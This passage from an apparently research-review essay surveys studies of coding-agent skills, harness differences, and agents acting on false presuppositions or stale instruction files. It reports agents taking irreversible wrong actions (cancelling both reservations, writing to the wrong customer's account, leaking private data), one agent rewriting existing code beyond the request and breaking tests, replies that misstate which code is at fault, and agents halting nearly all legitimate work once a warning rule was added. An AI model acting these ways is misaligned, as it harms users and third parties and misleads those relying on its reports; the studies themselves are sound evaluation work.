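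Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose skills and tasks. Li and colleagues took skills from the top quarter of their quality ratings and required tasks to be much easier with skills than without, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They therefore measured the gain from good skills on tasks that need them. Han and colleagues started from skills that were prominent on a marketplace and had a model write requirements to exercise each one. Their agents already passed three quarters of the checks without the skills, so the skills often repeated what the agents would have done anyway. In 69% of the pairs, the results with and without the skill were identical.

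Neither benchmark tests skills in randomly chosen settings. Han and colleagues matched each skill with a suitable repository and wrote the tasks around it, so even their near-zero average was measured under favorable conditions. A company that installs one skill in 40 repositories does not match the skill to each repository.

The averages also hide losses. On 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, agents did worse with the skills, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues traced the losses to skills that prescribe a single correct procedure, with no information about when it stops applying or what simpler method would work instead. In SWE-Skills-Bench, four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so one such result is weak evidence that a skill helps or harms. The evidence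 is stronger for two skills whose effects were consistent across all four combinations of model and harness. A guide to a configuration library raised scores by 17.7 points on average, and a guide to asynchronous programming in Python lowered them by 16 to 19 points.

Skills that agents wrote for themselves did worse still. Li and colleagues had an agent inspect a task and write a skill for it, then gave the skill to a fresh session of the same agent. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than for agents with no skill. Some of the fresh sessions never found the skill, and some followed wrong advice that the skill stated confidently. This happened even though the task, model and harness were the same and only the session changed.

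### The model and harness as part of the setting

Most of these comparisons vary the repository or the task. Cheng and colleagues used the same tasks from SkillsBench throughout and varied the system that ran them. The table gives the pass rate for each of their nine combinations, first without skills and then with them.

| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42% → 54% | 31% → 48% | 24% → 44% |
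| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34% → 44% | 36% → 50% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2% → 7% | 3% → 17% | 13% → 25% |

Skills helped on average in every setting, but the gain ranged from 4.6 to 19.5 points. The harness alone also made a large difference. Without skills, GPT-5.5 passed 42% of the tasks in Codex and 24% in OpenCode.

The same skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 36.78% of the tasks, but that count is weaker evidence than it looks because each combination attempted each task only three times with the skills and three times without. If a skill had no effect and every combination passed a task half the time, chance alone would produce at least one gain and at least one loss among the nine combinations about 95% of the time. For a task they passed one time in 20, the figure would still be 47%. The same caution applies to Han and colleagues' result. They ran one model in two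 harnesses and found that 40 of 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other, but nearly half would do that by chance if the skills had no effect.

The logs are better evidence, because they show how a skill can suit one combination and not another. One task was to schedule exams by any method. The skills recommended integer programming, a way of finding the best solution to a problem stated as equations. Without the skills, DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs, at least once with a simpler search method. With them, it timed out in all three, in one case after making a mistake in the equations and then repeatedly debugging the search. GPT-5.5 in the same harness passed all three runs with the same skills. In one run its solver also stopped early, but the agent switched to a simpler method and kept a workable schedule. The skills relied on the agent being able to either make the recommended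 method work or recognize when to abandon it.

Han and colleagues describe a skill whose value depended on what the agent already did without it. The skill covered a JavaScript testing program that was missing from the repository when the task began. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the program in only four of ten tasks and otherwise submitted code that it had not run through the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the program and ran the tests in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of model and agent software already installed the program nearly every time, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. A developer who tested the skill only on GPT-5.4-mini in Codex would have had strong evidence for publishing it, but that evidence would mostly not have applied to the other three combinations.

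Studies that move skills from one model to another differ on how often this does harm. *SkillGen* (2026) made 120 such transfers, and in 30% of them the receiving model did worse than with no skill. The other 70% include skills that the method had already switched off, which could have no effect. In *OpenSkill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced skills by three different methods for use by four weaker models. Skills from two of the methods transferred reasonably well, but those from the third did worse than no skill. The best evidence that transfers can avoid harm comes from *SkillOpt* (2026), which improves a skill by testing successive versions. None of its reported transfers to another model, harness or benchmark scored lower than using no skill. A skill can therefore still work after a change of model, and how it is written seems to matter a good deal.

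It is harder to predict when a skill written on one agent will be safe and useful on another, which the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists as an open problem. Some researchers adapt the skill to its new setting. *Skill Transfer* (2026) rewrites skills that work for a strong agent so that a particular weak one can use them. *SkVM* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a skill as source code and each pairing of model and harness as a different processor. It measures what each pairing can do and compiles the skill to suit it, which raised completion rates across eight models and three harnesses. Both approaches require knowing where the skill will run, and the author of a public skill doesn't know that.

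### Settings that one harness applies and another ignores

A skill's header can include an optional field, `allowed-tools`, which lists tools approved in advance for the skill to use. Agent Skills' *Specification* calls the field experimental and warns that support may vary between agents. Support varies even among Anthropic's own products. The company says the field works in the Claude Code command-line program but has no effect for skills used through its software development kit, a library for building other agents.

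Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that where the harness doesn't read the field, the skill runs with whatever tools the surrounding application provides. A skill whose author listed only harmless tools may run with many more, and a skill that needs an approved command may be unable to run it. A blocked command usually causes a visible error, but extra permissions cause none, and the header still contains the list that the harness ignored.

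The same paper describes a larger difference of this kind. A skill used through Anthropic's API runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. In Claude Code, the same file can run with all the user's permissions, although Claude Code now offers isolation as an option. A clean-up script that deletes too much might do no harm in the sandbox but erase a week's work on a laptop.

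Harnesses also add their own features. Anthropic's additions to the shared standard in Claude Code include a setting that controls whether the model can start a skill or only a person can. If a company relied on that setting to keep a deployment skill under human control and then moved the skill to a harness that doesn't support it, the model might start the skill without being asked. Harnesses can also differ in how they find skills. A user's bug report, *Cursor SDK local agents mis-scope project skills for git subdirectories*, describes an agent that picked up skills from the top of a repository although it had been started in a subfolder, and missed others that were linked from elsewhere. The header has an optional field for stating which product a skill is meant for, but the specification says most skills don't need it.

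### Rules written for older models

The model can change while everything else stays the same. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (August 2026) describes how this leaves instruction files full of old rules. When a model makes a mistake, someone adds a rule against it. The rule stays after a better model replaces that one, because nobody has to justify keeping it.

Some of these rules, such as "Think step by step" and "Read every file before making a change", were written to get more careful work out of earlier models, not to explain the project. According to Microsoft, capable models don't need them, and rigid procedures can lead to unnecessary exploration or clash with the available tools. Other rules accurately warned about a broken script or package, but agents keep avoiding it after someone has fixed it. The article recommends writing for a class of models rather than one version, and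 deleting any support that a newer model doesn't need.

This advice comes from a product manager and has no measurements behind it, but it fits the measured cases. The JavaScript skill supplied a step that one combination tended to skip and the others didn't, and an upgrade could turn an agent that skips the step into one that doesn't. The 67 cases of excessive checking show how such a rule can waste effort once the agent no longer needs it. The result is usually still correct, so the waste can continue until someone compares it with a run without the rule.

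### Relevance to the task and fit to the setting

Dong and colleagues confirmed 125 failures, and only 2 came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. In the rest, the skill was about the right subject. This is partly a result of their method, because their search kept only skills with similar descriptions and the agent could decline to load one. But agents and marketplaces also filter skills by subject, and that kind of filter didn't prevent these failures.

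Cheng and colleagues tested how much a better judgment of relevance would help. For 23 tasks, they searched a collection of 37,596 public skills and had Claude Opus 4.6 read the candidates in full and rank them. They then ran the five most relevant skills for each task in three combinations of model and harness. With the top-ranked skill, the pass rate rose from 36% to 42% in one combination and from 29% to 41% in another, but fell from 17% to 14% in the third. In 16 of the 69 pairings of task and combination, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one, though with three runs each, some of those differences will be due to chance.

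One task was to clean up medical laboratory data in which the units were mixed up. The top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter, but it required the original unit of each value, which the data didn't include. The agent had to infer the units from the plausible range for each measurement, discard incomplete records and repair the number formats. The converter covered none of these steps. The second-ranked skill, for cleaning clinical data, covered more of them.

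Cheng and colleagues then re-ranked the candidates by how many of the task's operations each one supported, subtracting points for procedures that broke an explicit constraint. The pass rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points, or three to four extra successes in 69 runs. The researchers designed the method after looking at the same tasks, so it needs a test on new ones. Comparing operations is still more useful than comparing subject matter, because it takes into account what the skill needs in order to work.

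*SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence for skills comes from tests in which somebody has picked the right skill by hand and the agent has no memory of earlier work. In ordinary use, the agent chooses from whatever is installed. Suppose the company turns the Friday prompt into a skill described as "Deletes merged branches. Use for weekly repository clean-up." The agent compares the weekly request with that description and finds a perfect match. Both are the same in all 40 repositories, so the agent finds the same match in the ones that squash their branches or keep `release/2.x`.

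## False presuppositions and what agents notice of them

People also act on requests based on false assumptions, and philosophers and linguists have worked out in some detail how this happens. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns that theory into a standard for when an agent may act and tests how often agents meet it.

### What a request takes for granted

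The standard example of a false presupposition is "The king of France is wise", spoken when France has no king. Bertrand Russell treated the king's existence as part of what the sentence asserts, which makes the sentence false. In 1950, P. F. Strawson argued instead that the speaker presupposes a king without asserting that there is one (Cohen 2008, lecture notes). On this view, if there is no king, the speaker has referred to nobody, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

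*Strawson on Referring*, a set of notes on the same article, points out that words which normally pick out an object may fail to do so in some contexts. The name `main` in the Friday prompt is such a word. It fails to refer in a repository that has no `main`, where Git stops with an error. Strawson's point does not cover the harder case of a repository with an abandoned `main`, because the name still refers to a branch.

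Later work considered whole contexts rather than single names. In *Presupposition and linguistic context* (1974), Karttunen proposed that a sentence's presuppositions determine the contexts in which a speaker can appropriately use it. Irene Heim developed this idea in 1983, proposing that a context admits a sentence only if its background assumptions already entail the sentence's presuppositions. This explains why the order of clauses matters. "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep" sounds normal, but "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd because the first half already presupposes the second.

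The background assumptions come from the people talking. Stalnaker (1973) observes that people make requests and give commands, as well as make statements, "against a background of common knowledge", or what they present as common knowledge. Roughly, a speaker presupposes something if they are disposed to talk as though they take it for granted and assume their audience does too. Stalnaker (2002) calls this shared background the common ground, a term he traces to lectures by Paul Grice.

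Stalnaker's definition covers assumptions that no particular word expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who presupposes that the listener knows English, although the words themselves don't require it. Most of the Friday prompt's assumptions are of this kind. The phrase "merged into main" does require a branch named `main`, which a close reader can spot. But the prompt also assumes that merged branches are no longer needed and that somebody reads the report, and no phrase in it requires either.

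Requests also have conditions that statements lack. J. L. Austin called the conditions a speech act must meet to succeed its felicity conditions. John Searle, building on Austin's work, listed the hearer's ability to do the act as a preparatory condition of a request. This condition gives little protection when the hearer is an agent with a shell, because the agent can delete `release/2.x`.

### Accommodation when nobody can object

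Missing presuppositions rarely stop a conversation. If someone mentions that Fred's children are asleep, a listener who didn't know that Fred had children will normally accept that he does. Lewis (1979) calls this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. When a remark requires a presupposition that isn't yet in place, it comes into existence at once, "provided that nobody objects", for example by saying "But France has three kings!" If nobody objects, the context adjusts "quietly and without fuss" (von Fintel 2006, *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*).

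Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball, in which a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches. Walking after only three doesn't make it true that there were four. Similarly, accommodating a false claim about a repository's branches changes what the hearer takes for granted but not the branches themselves, so the hearer ends up with a false belief.

Accommodation also applies to permission. In another of Lewis's examples, one person has agreed to be under another's control. When the person in charge says an action is permitted or forbidden, it becomes so, but only within the limits of the agreed control. An agent that treated every instruction as coming from someone entitled to give it would take the Friday prompt as permission to delete `release/2.x`, even if the decision belonged to a release manager who had never seen the prompt.

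Lewis gives a related account, in which a phrase such as "the dog" refers to the most salient dog, meaning the one that stands out most in the situation, even if there are others. A speaker and listener in the same room will usually agree on which dog that is.

None of these papers discusses standing instructions, so applying them to agents is an inference. Lewis's proviso protects people only if somebody who knows the facts is present when the instruction is given and can object. A developer who asks a colleague to delete the merged branches may hear "but we squash here", and can then change the request. The Friday prompt allows no such exchange, because its author wrote it months ago for another repository and the people who know about `release/2.x` may never have read it. The lack of objections on Friday night therefore doesn't show that anybody agrees. The author and the agent also don't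 share a room, so whatever the agent's tools return is most salient to it.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a tool result can replace the missing objection. A search that finds two matching records, for example, gives the agent information that a well-informed listener would have supplied. This works only if the tool returns the relevant fact and the agent treats it as an objection.

### When an agent may act

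Zhao and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The request rests on the claim that exactly one reservation fits. Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the act meets one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

a is licensed ⇔ for every φ in Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q<sub>a</sub> ∩ V<sub>a</sub>, or φ ∈ D<sub>a</sub>

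Here *a* is the action, *u* is the instruction, and Π(*u*) is the set of claims the instruction relies on. Each claim φ is the set of possible situations in which it is true, and the evidence σ is the set of situations that could have produced what the agent has observed.

In the first condition, σ ⊆ φ, the evidence establishes the claim, because the claim is true in every situation the evidence allows. For example, a search that lists all matches and finds one reservation establishes that there is exactly one. If the search finds two, the evidence refutes the claim, because no remaining situation has exactly one. If the search may have stopped at the first match, the claim is still open.

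An open or refuted claim can still meet the second condition if the agent asked the user about it as an open question (Q<sub>a</sub>) and the user either decided it in favor of the action or explicitly authorized the action anyway (V<sub>a</sub>). The third condition is disclosure (D<sub>a</sub>). The agent may cancel one reservation first and then mention that a second one matches, but only if the user can still undo the cancellation.

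American agency law has a similar rule. Under the 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, which Zhao and colleagues quote, an agent who should realize that an instruction could be read in conflicting ways is ordinarily not authorized to act on it.

Deleting `release/2.x` under the Friday prompt assumes, among other things, that nobody still needs the branch. A release script that names the branch would refute this, and the release manager could settle the question. The agent could also delete the branch and disclose its doubt, because `main` contains all the commits and anybody who knows the right one can recreate the branch there. But "deleted 6 merged branches" doesn't disclose that doubt. The agent would have to report that `release/2.x` might still be in use, and somebody would have to read the report before the next fix or release script needed the branch.

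The standard is strict because it requires the agent to look or ask, however unlikely a problem is. It also covers every claim in Π(u) without giving the agent a way to list them. The relevant claim is easy to find for Sophia Silva's reservation, but listing the claims for a copied instruction is as hard for the agent as for a developer planning tests.

### When looking cannot help

Some false assumptions leave no trace in anything the agent may read. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple bound for these cases. They compare two worlds, each consisting of the records, the tools, the user and the operator's standing instructions. The worlds are observationally equivalent if, whatever has happened so far, every permitted read returns results with the same probabilities in both. Let α<sub>w</sub>(π) be the probability that an agent following policy π in world w acts before it asks anything. For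 equivalent worlds w and w′ with the same instructions,

α<sub>w</sub>(π) = α<sub>w′</sub>(π)

The proof goes move by move. The agent starts with the same text in both worlds, so it chooses its first move with the same probabilities. If that move is a read, each possible result has the same probability in both worlds. Given the same result, the agent has the same information when it chooses its second move, and the same reasoning applies to each later move until it acts or asks.

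If the worlds are only nearly equivalent, the acting rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between their transcript distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts. For example, if a warning sign appears in 5% of runs in one world and never in the other, and the worlds are otherwise identical, the acting rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

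Two identical repositories can each contain a fully merged branch that everybody has forgotten in one case and that a customer's build system reads every night in the other. If nothing in the repository mentions the build system and the agent may read only the repository, it will delete the branch equally often in both cases. A more capable model might delete the branch that is in use less often, but it would then have to delete the forgotten one less often too.

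The same applies to added checks, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that reviews each action. If a check lowers the deletion rate from 90% to 30% when the customer needs the branch, it also lowers the rate to 30% when nobody needs it. The agent needs new information to tell the two cases apart, such as the server's access log or an answer from somebody who knows whether the branch is needed.

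The bound concerns everything the agent *may* read, so it excuses fewer mistakes than it might seem to. The name `release/2.x` is evidence, and so is a script that uses the branch. GitHub's record of a squashed branch is also evidence if the agent has access to it, even if the agent never looks there.

The bound also applies only up to the first question. In an unattended run, a question may get no answer before the work is due.

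### One matching record or two

To find out what agents do with such evidence, Zhao and colleagues built 16 small tasks in 14 domains. In each, a user asked for an irreversible action on a record, such as canceling Sophia Silva's reservation. The agent had tools to search for records, open one and perform the action, and its system prompt stated only its role. The researchers varied how many records matched and how much the search revealed about that number. Each agent attempted every version 80 times, and a program checked the tool log for the action.

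They ran 36 earlier agents from many vendors, and they ran three of the newest models as of October 2026 on selected versions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted.

| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
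| The first of two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, from a tool described as returning only the first | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(One of the earlier agents did not run the version with the note.)

When two records matched, acting was wrong in every version, because the agent couldn't know which reservation the user meant. But in the second row, the agent had little reason to suspect a problem, because the tool was described like one that returns every match. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat this result mainly as a test of the tool.

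The count is a better test of the agent. It shows as clearly as a list would that more than one reservation fits, and the agent could have found the second record with one more search call. The earlier agents still canceled in more than half of the runs. Most of them reported the count correctly when asked about it separately, so the problem was often how they used the information, which the next section covers.

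Part of the problem was that the earlier agents often didn't open the second record. They acted in 8% of the runs where they opened it (72 of 855) and 74% of the runs where they didn't (1,496 of 2,025). The agents chose whether to look, so careful agents could account for some of this difference. But for the same agent on the same task, the acting rate was still 48 percentage points lower on average in runs where it opened the record. More reasoning also seems to help. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs where it opened the second record from 8% to 95% and cut wrong actions from 95% to 3%. It still acted nearly every time there was only one record. The three newest models opened the second record in every run with a count.

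Agents varied widely around these averages. Llama 4 Maverick acted in 98% of runs even when it saw both reservations. Mistral Large 3 never acted when it saw both, but it also acted in only 8% of runs with a single match, so its good score reflects a general reluctance to act. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues also report results for the 18 agents that reliably acted on a clear request. Those agents acted in 65% of runs with a count and 24% of runs with a list.

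The note about possible further matches illustrates the bound. It made the newest models cautious, but they were just as cautious when there was only one record, acting in 4%, 13% and 6% of those runs. The note was the same in both cases, so it couldn't help the models tell them apart.

Instructing agents to ask when a description fits several records had mixed effects. The earlier agents acted after a count in 9% of runs with this instruction, down from 54%. The instruction worked selectively for seven of the 36 agents, but 16 acted in no more than a quarter of runs even when one matching record was plainly visible. When the search returned only the first match, the rate at which each agent acted under this instruction differed by at most 9 percentage points between one record and two.

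The form of the request also matters. In one version, the user first named a passenger with a single reservation and then asked the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's too. The search listed two reservations for Silva. Of the 36 earlier agents, 29 acted on the ambiguous part in at least a third of their runs. They canceled both of her reservations in 1,634 of the 1,872 runs in which they acted. Once the agents had started on a list of chores, they seem to have been more inclined to do too much than to stop. The Friday prompt is also a list of chores, and its deletion step can cover many branches at once.

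Agents seldom disclosed that there was another match. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents an action that the user could undo, and 12 of them acted after a count of two matches. Eleven of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 63% of its runs with the irreversible action, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

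### False claims about the record in hand

A user may also state an assumption outright. In another 16 tasks, the user asked for an action and gave a reason for thinking it safe, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." In the false cases, the folder's record showed one item. In a similar task, the user asked the agent to delete the Git branch `retry-handling`, saying it had no open pull requests, but the record showed one.

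The table compares these tasks with the reservation tasks, with and without the user's claim. The folder rows cover 27 earlier agents and the reservation rows cover 18. Each group consists of the agents that reliably acted when nothing was wrong, and each row is an average over 16 tasks.

| Request | Nothing in the way | Item or second match counted | Item or second match listed |
|---|---|---|---|
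| "Delete the folder" | 83% | 67% | 69% |
| "Delete the folder. It is empty." | 95% | 28% | 29% |
| "Cancel the reservation" | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| "Cancel the reservation. There is only one." | 98% | 78% | 33% |

When the user said the folder was empty, agents deleted empty folders more often and folders with an item in them far less often. Deleting a folder with a file in it isn't necessarily a mistake if the user never called it empty. Agents also opened the contents in 42% of cases where the claim was false, compared with 13% when the user made no claim. For the folder, a count of the items worked as well as a list of them.

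The sentence "There is only one" had the opposite effect, and agents canceled more often when the count contradicted it. In the clearest example, adding the sentence reduced how often GLM-4.7 opened the second reservation from 79% of runs to 5%, and its wrong cancellations rose from 9% to 95%. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record unless that record is in view. This fits the averages, but the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. For example, an item in a supposedly empty folder proves the user wrong, whereas an agent that finds a second reservation may still have the right one.

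If the pattern carries over to standing instructions, writing an assumption down will help only in some cases. An agent told to "Delete the merged branches, which have no open pull requests" can check each branch for open pull requests before deleting it. But "Main is the only trunk" is a claim about other branches, and might discourage the agent from looking for another trunk. Nobody has tested this on instruction files, and Zhao and colleagues excluded claims about ownership and authority from their study.

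### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues also found a hidden assumption in tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent does customer service for a simulated shop. One of the agent's tools looks up a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match, which is correct only if no two customers share both. This is true of all 500 customers in the published data, so no test on that data could reveal the problem.

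The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the original to 87 tasks. Thirteen earlier agents attempted each task once, which gave 1,131 conversations for each version of the lookup. Another model played the customer making the request. In the results below, that customer knew their street address and gave it truthfully if asked. A wrong-account write changes the second customer's records or uses their payment method. A leak is a message that shows the requester private data from the second customer's account.

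| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match, requester stored first | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| All matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| All matches, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check on the server | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

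The second and third rows differ only in the order of two records in a database. Agents wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations with one order and in none with the other, although the tool's assumption was equally false in both. A company that tried the agent only with the order that produced no wrong-account writes would see no sign of trouble. In 205 of the 292 conversations with a wrong-account write, the agent never questioned the account before writing to it.

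Better models still had this problem. With the unlucky order, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote to the wrong account 11 times in 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol did so seven times in 40. Both models always looked further when search results included a count showing a second record, but this lookup returned no count. When the lookup returned both accounts, neither model wrote to the wrong one.

Returning all matches reduced the harm but exposed the other customer's data, because agents often read both profiles to work out which was right. When part of the address was hidden, agents instead revealed the other customer's street name while asking the requester to choose, in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could be measured.

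With the street check, the server withheld both accounts until the agent supplied a street that matched one of them. The zeros for writes and leaks follow from this design, since a truthful requester can't unlock the other account. The experiment adds evidence that the check didn't get in the way. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, against 66.0% with one customer, and the statistical interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to 5.1 points. The researchers didn't test requesters who lie about their street or don't know it, and they didn't compare the check with simply telling the agent to ask for the street.

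Adding a rule to the prompt reduced task completion much more. The researchers had the original lookup warn that other customers might match, and added a policy that such a result doesn't establish who the user is. The two newest models made no wrong-account writes, because they stopped making changes altogether. In tasks with only one such customer, their completions fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80. The bound again predicts this result, because the warning was the same whether or not a second customer existed.

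Lookups that hide a second match completely are probably rare. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four clear examples. A more common problem is a tool that caps the number of records it returns without indicating that there are more. This was true of about 40% of the capped tools they found in agent toolkits and in servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. In most cases, the underlying service indicated that more records existed, but the tool dropped that information. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear. The researchers picked the tools by hand, so the percentages may not be typical.

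Such a limit could still matter to the company with 40 repositories. A tool that returns at most 30 branches would show every branch in a small home repository but only some of the branches in a large one. The agent would clean up the branches it saw and report that it had finished.

### Other tests of false premises

Researchers have studied false presuppositions in questions since the 1970s, when they examined database queries. Recent tests use questions such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" Agents add the risk of acting on a mistaken answer.

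*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests a mistake similar to the Friday prompt's, using 8,115 queries in which a person asks for help with a method that doesn't suit their goal. In one, a baker whose frosting keeps sliding off asks how to make it thicker, when the problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. The developer who asks for branches "already merged into main" in a repository that squash-merges makes a similar mistake, because the stated method no longer clears out finished work.

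On questions from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, the five models identified the misconception in at most 63% of their answers, compared with 79% to 90% of human answers. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the researchers chose discussions in which somebody had already pointed out this kind of mistake. But when offered a literal answer and one that addressed the person's actual goal, the models preferred the second in up to 84% of cases. Even when the researchers supplied that goal, most models emphasized it less in their answers than people did. The benchmark covers written advice, which a reader can question before following it.

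A flaw in an agent's instruction may show only once the agent starts work. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes such instructions among six situations that tend to make agents act on fabricated or misread information. Another of the six is a goal that looks reasonable but is impossible in the agent's environment.

*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of false premises by taking tasks that at least two of three models could complete and using a language model to introduce faults into the instructions. On operating-system and database tasks, false premises lowered the scores of seven models by an average of 41% relative to the original instructions. On tasks that used outside services, the drop was 34%, the largest for any of the four kinds of fault. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current ones may do better.

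The researchers then let the agents ask a simulated user questions. On the operating-system and database tasks, this recovered about 8 percentage points on average when the premise was false, compared with 20 when a value was missing or wrong. A false premise leaves no obvious gap to ask about, unlike a missing date or file name. On tasks that used outside services, the option to ask lowered scores, partly because some agents stopped following the tools' strict format and others gave up too early.

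In operating-system and database tasks that involved high-risk tools, agents also used one before asking for clarification in about 70% of the cases with a false premise. This figure probably overstates how reckless the agents were, because Bao and colleagues counted every such action as unsafe unless the agent had asked first. An agent that inspected the files and confirmed the action was safe first would still fail their test, though it would meet the look-or-ask standard. The simulated user also knew the original goal and could guide the agent back to it. An agent running the Friday prompt would need to reach someone who knew both what the prompt's author wanted and how this repository works, and if the automation was copied, different people may know each.

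## Why agents follow an instruction they can see is out of date

Many of the earlier agents that canceled one of Sophia Silva's reservations could report that there were two. Similarly, current agents can notice that an instruction file contradicts the code it describes and still not act on the contradiction.

### How many instruction files are out of date

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran a checker for README files on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The checker collects names of functions, files and constants from an instruction file, and counts a name as outdated if it was in the code when the file first appeared but is missing from the current code. Only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were outdated, but 23.0% of the repositories had at least one. The checker sometimes flags ordinary words as code, and only 32 of 50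 hits inspected by hand were clearly genuine. It also misses anything added to an instruction file after its first version. Treude and Baltes therefore present the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible rather than as a precise estimate.

Companies seldom revisit these files. For *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined 441 company repositories, 217 of which had instruction files, agent definitions or other AI configuration. Teams had never modified 73.8% of these files after first committing them. An unmodified file can still be correct, especially since the study covered only about 14 months. But many files get little scrutiny to begin with. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) describe a common mistake they call "init fossilization", in which an agent generates the file with a setup command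 and nobody reviews it afterwards.

Instruction files go out of date in busy projects too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that a skill file at Supabase, a database company, still listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to version 19. In Codex's own repository, an AGENTS.md file contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

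A file can also disagree with the code without being out of date. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (November 2026), Ghimire and Damian checked architectural claims in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects, including 41,090 claims that name a folder or file. About 2.2% of those 41,090 claims were wrong. When a correct one went out of date, developers fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit that moved the code.

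The second kind is a rule about which parts of a program may import other parts or use a particular library. Existing code already violated 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending imports predated the project's first instruction file. Many of these rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. One file forbids imports of MUI, a library of interface components, because the team is "actively removing" it, yet the code had 132 such imports when the rule was added.

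### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu tested what agents do when the instruction file is out of date. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with a request for a new feature, an instruction file, three to eight working modules, and passing tests. The code in each project consistently used one set of conventions, and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the file might call for progress messages with `print()` when every module used Python's `logging` library.

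Each feature involved four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds that included how to store amounts of money and how to read configuration. The requests described the feature but never mentioned conventions. Each kind of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model that preferred `logging` would gain nothing overall. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence, discussed below.

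Without that sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices (649 of 720) and the code in 4.2%. Both agents usually followed the file for 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time.

In 79 of Claude Code's 80 runs, the final reply named the conflict between the file and the code, but 86.2% of the choices in those runs still followed the file. In one run, the agent concluded that the code was at fault. Its reply listed four of the project's existing modules, which still used `logging` and other conventions that the file ruled out, and said that they "go against CLAUDE.md".

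These runs are not silent failures by the definition used here, because anyone who reads the reply will learn about the conflict. But the reply presents working code as the violation, so the reader may draw the wrong conclusion. Codex CLI gave less warning, naming the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without mentioning any disagreement.

In the other 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file. The rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, although the request was only for a new feature. After each run, Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests, so changes to the tests could not hide the damage. Those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent replaced an object named `Column` with plain text constants, as the file specified, and the tests could no longer import `Column`.

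Every run that didn't change the existing code passed its tests. A new module that uses `print()` in a project that uses `logging` still works, so tests of the feature don't detect the mismatch. An outdated command or path can also go unnoticed if the agent finds a way around it.

### A correct file, no file and an outdated file

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had already found that agents follow a written standard when existing code contradicts it. Their projects contained a STYLE.md file with ten rules, and existing modules that broke either four or all ten. In 39 trials across two harnesses, agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted.

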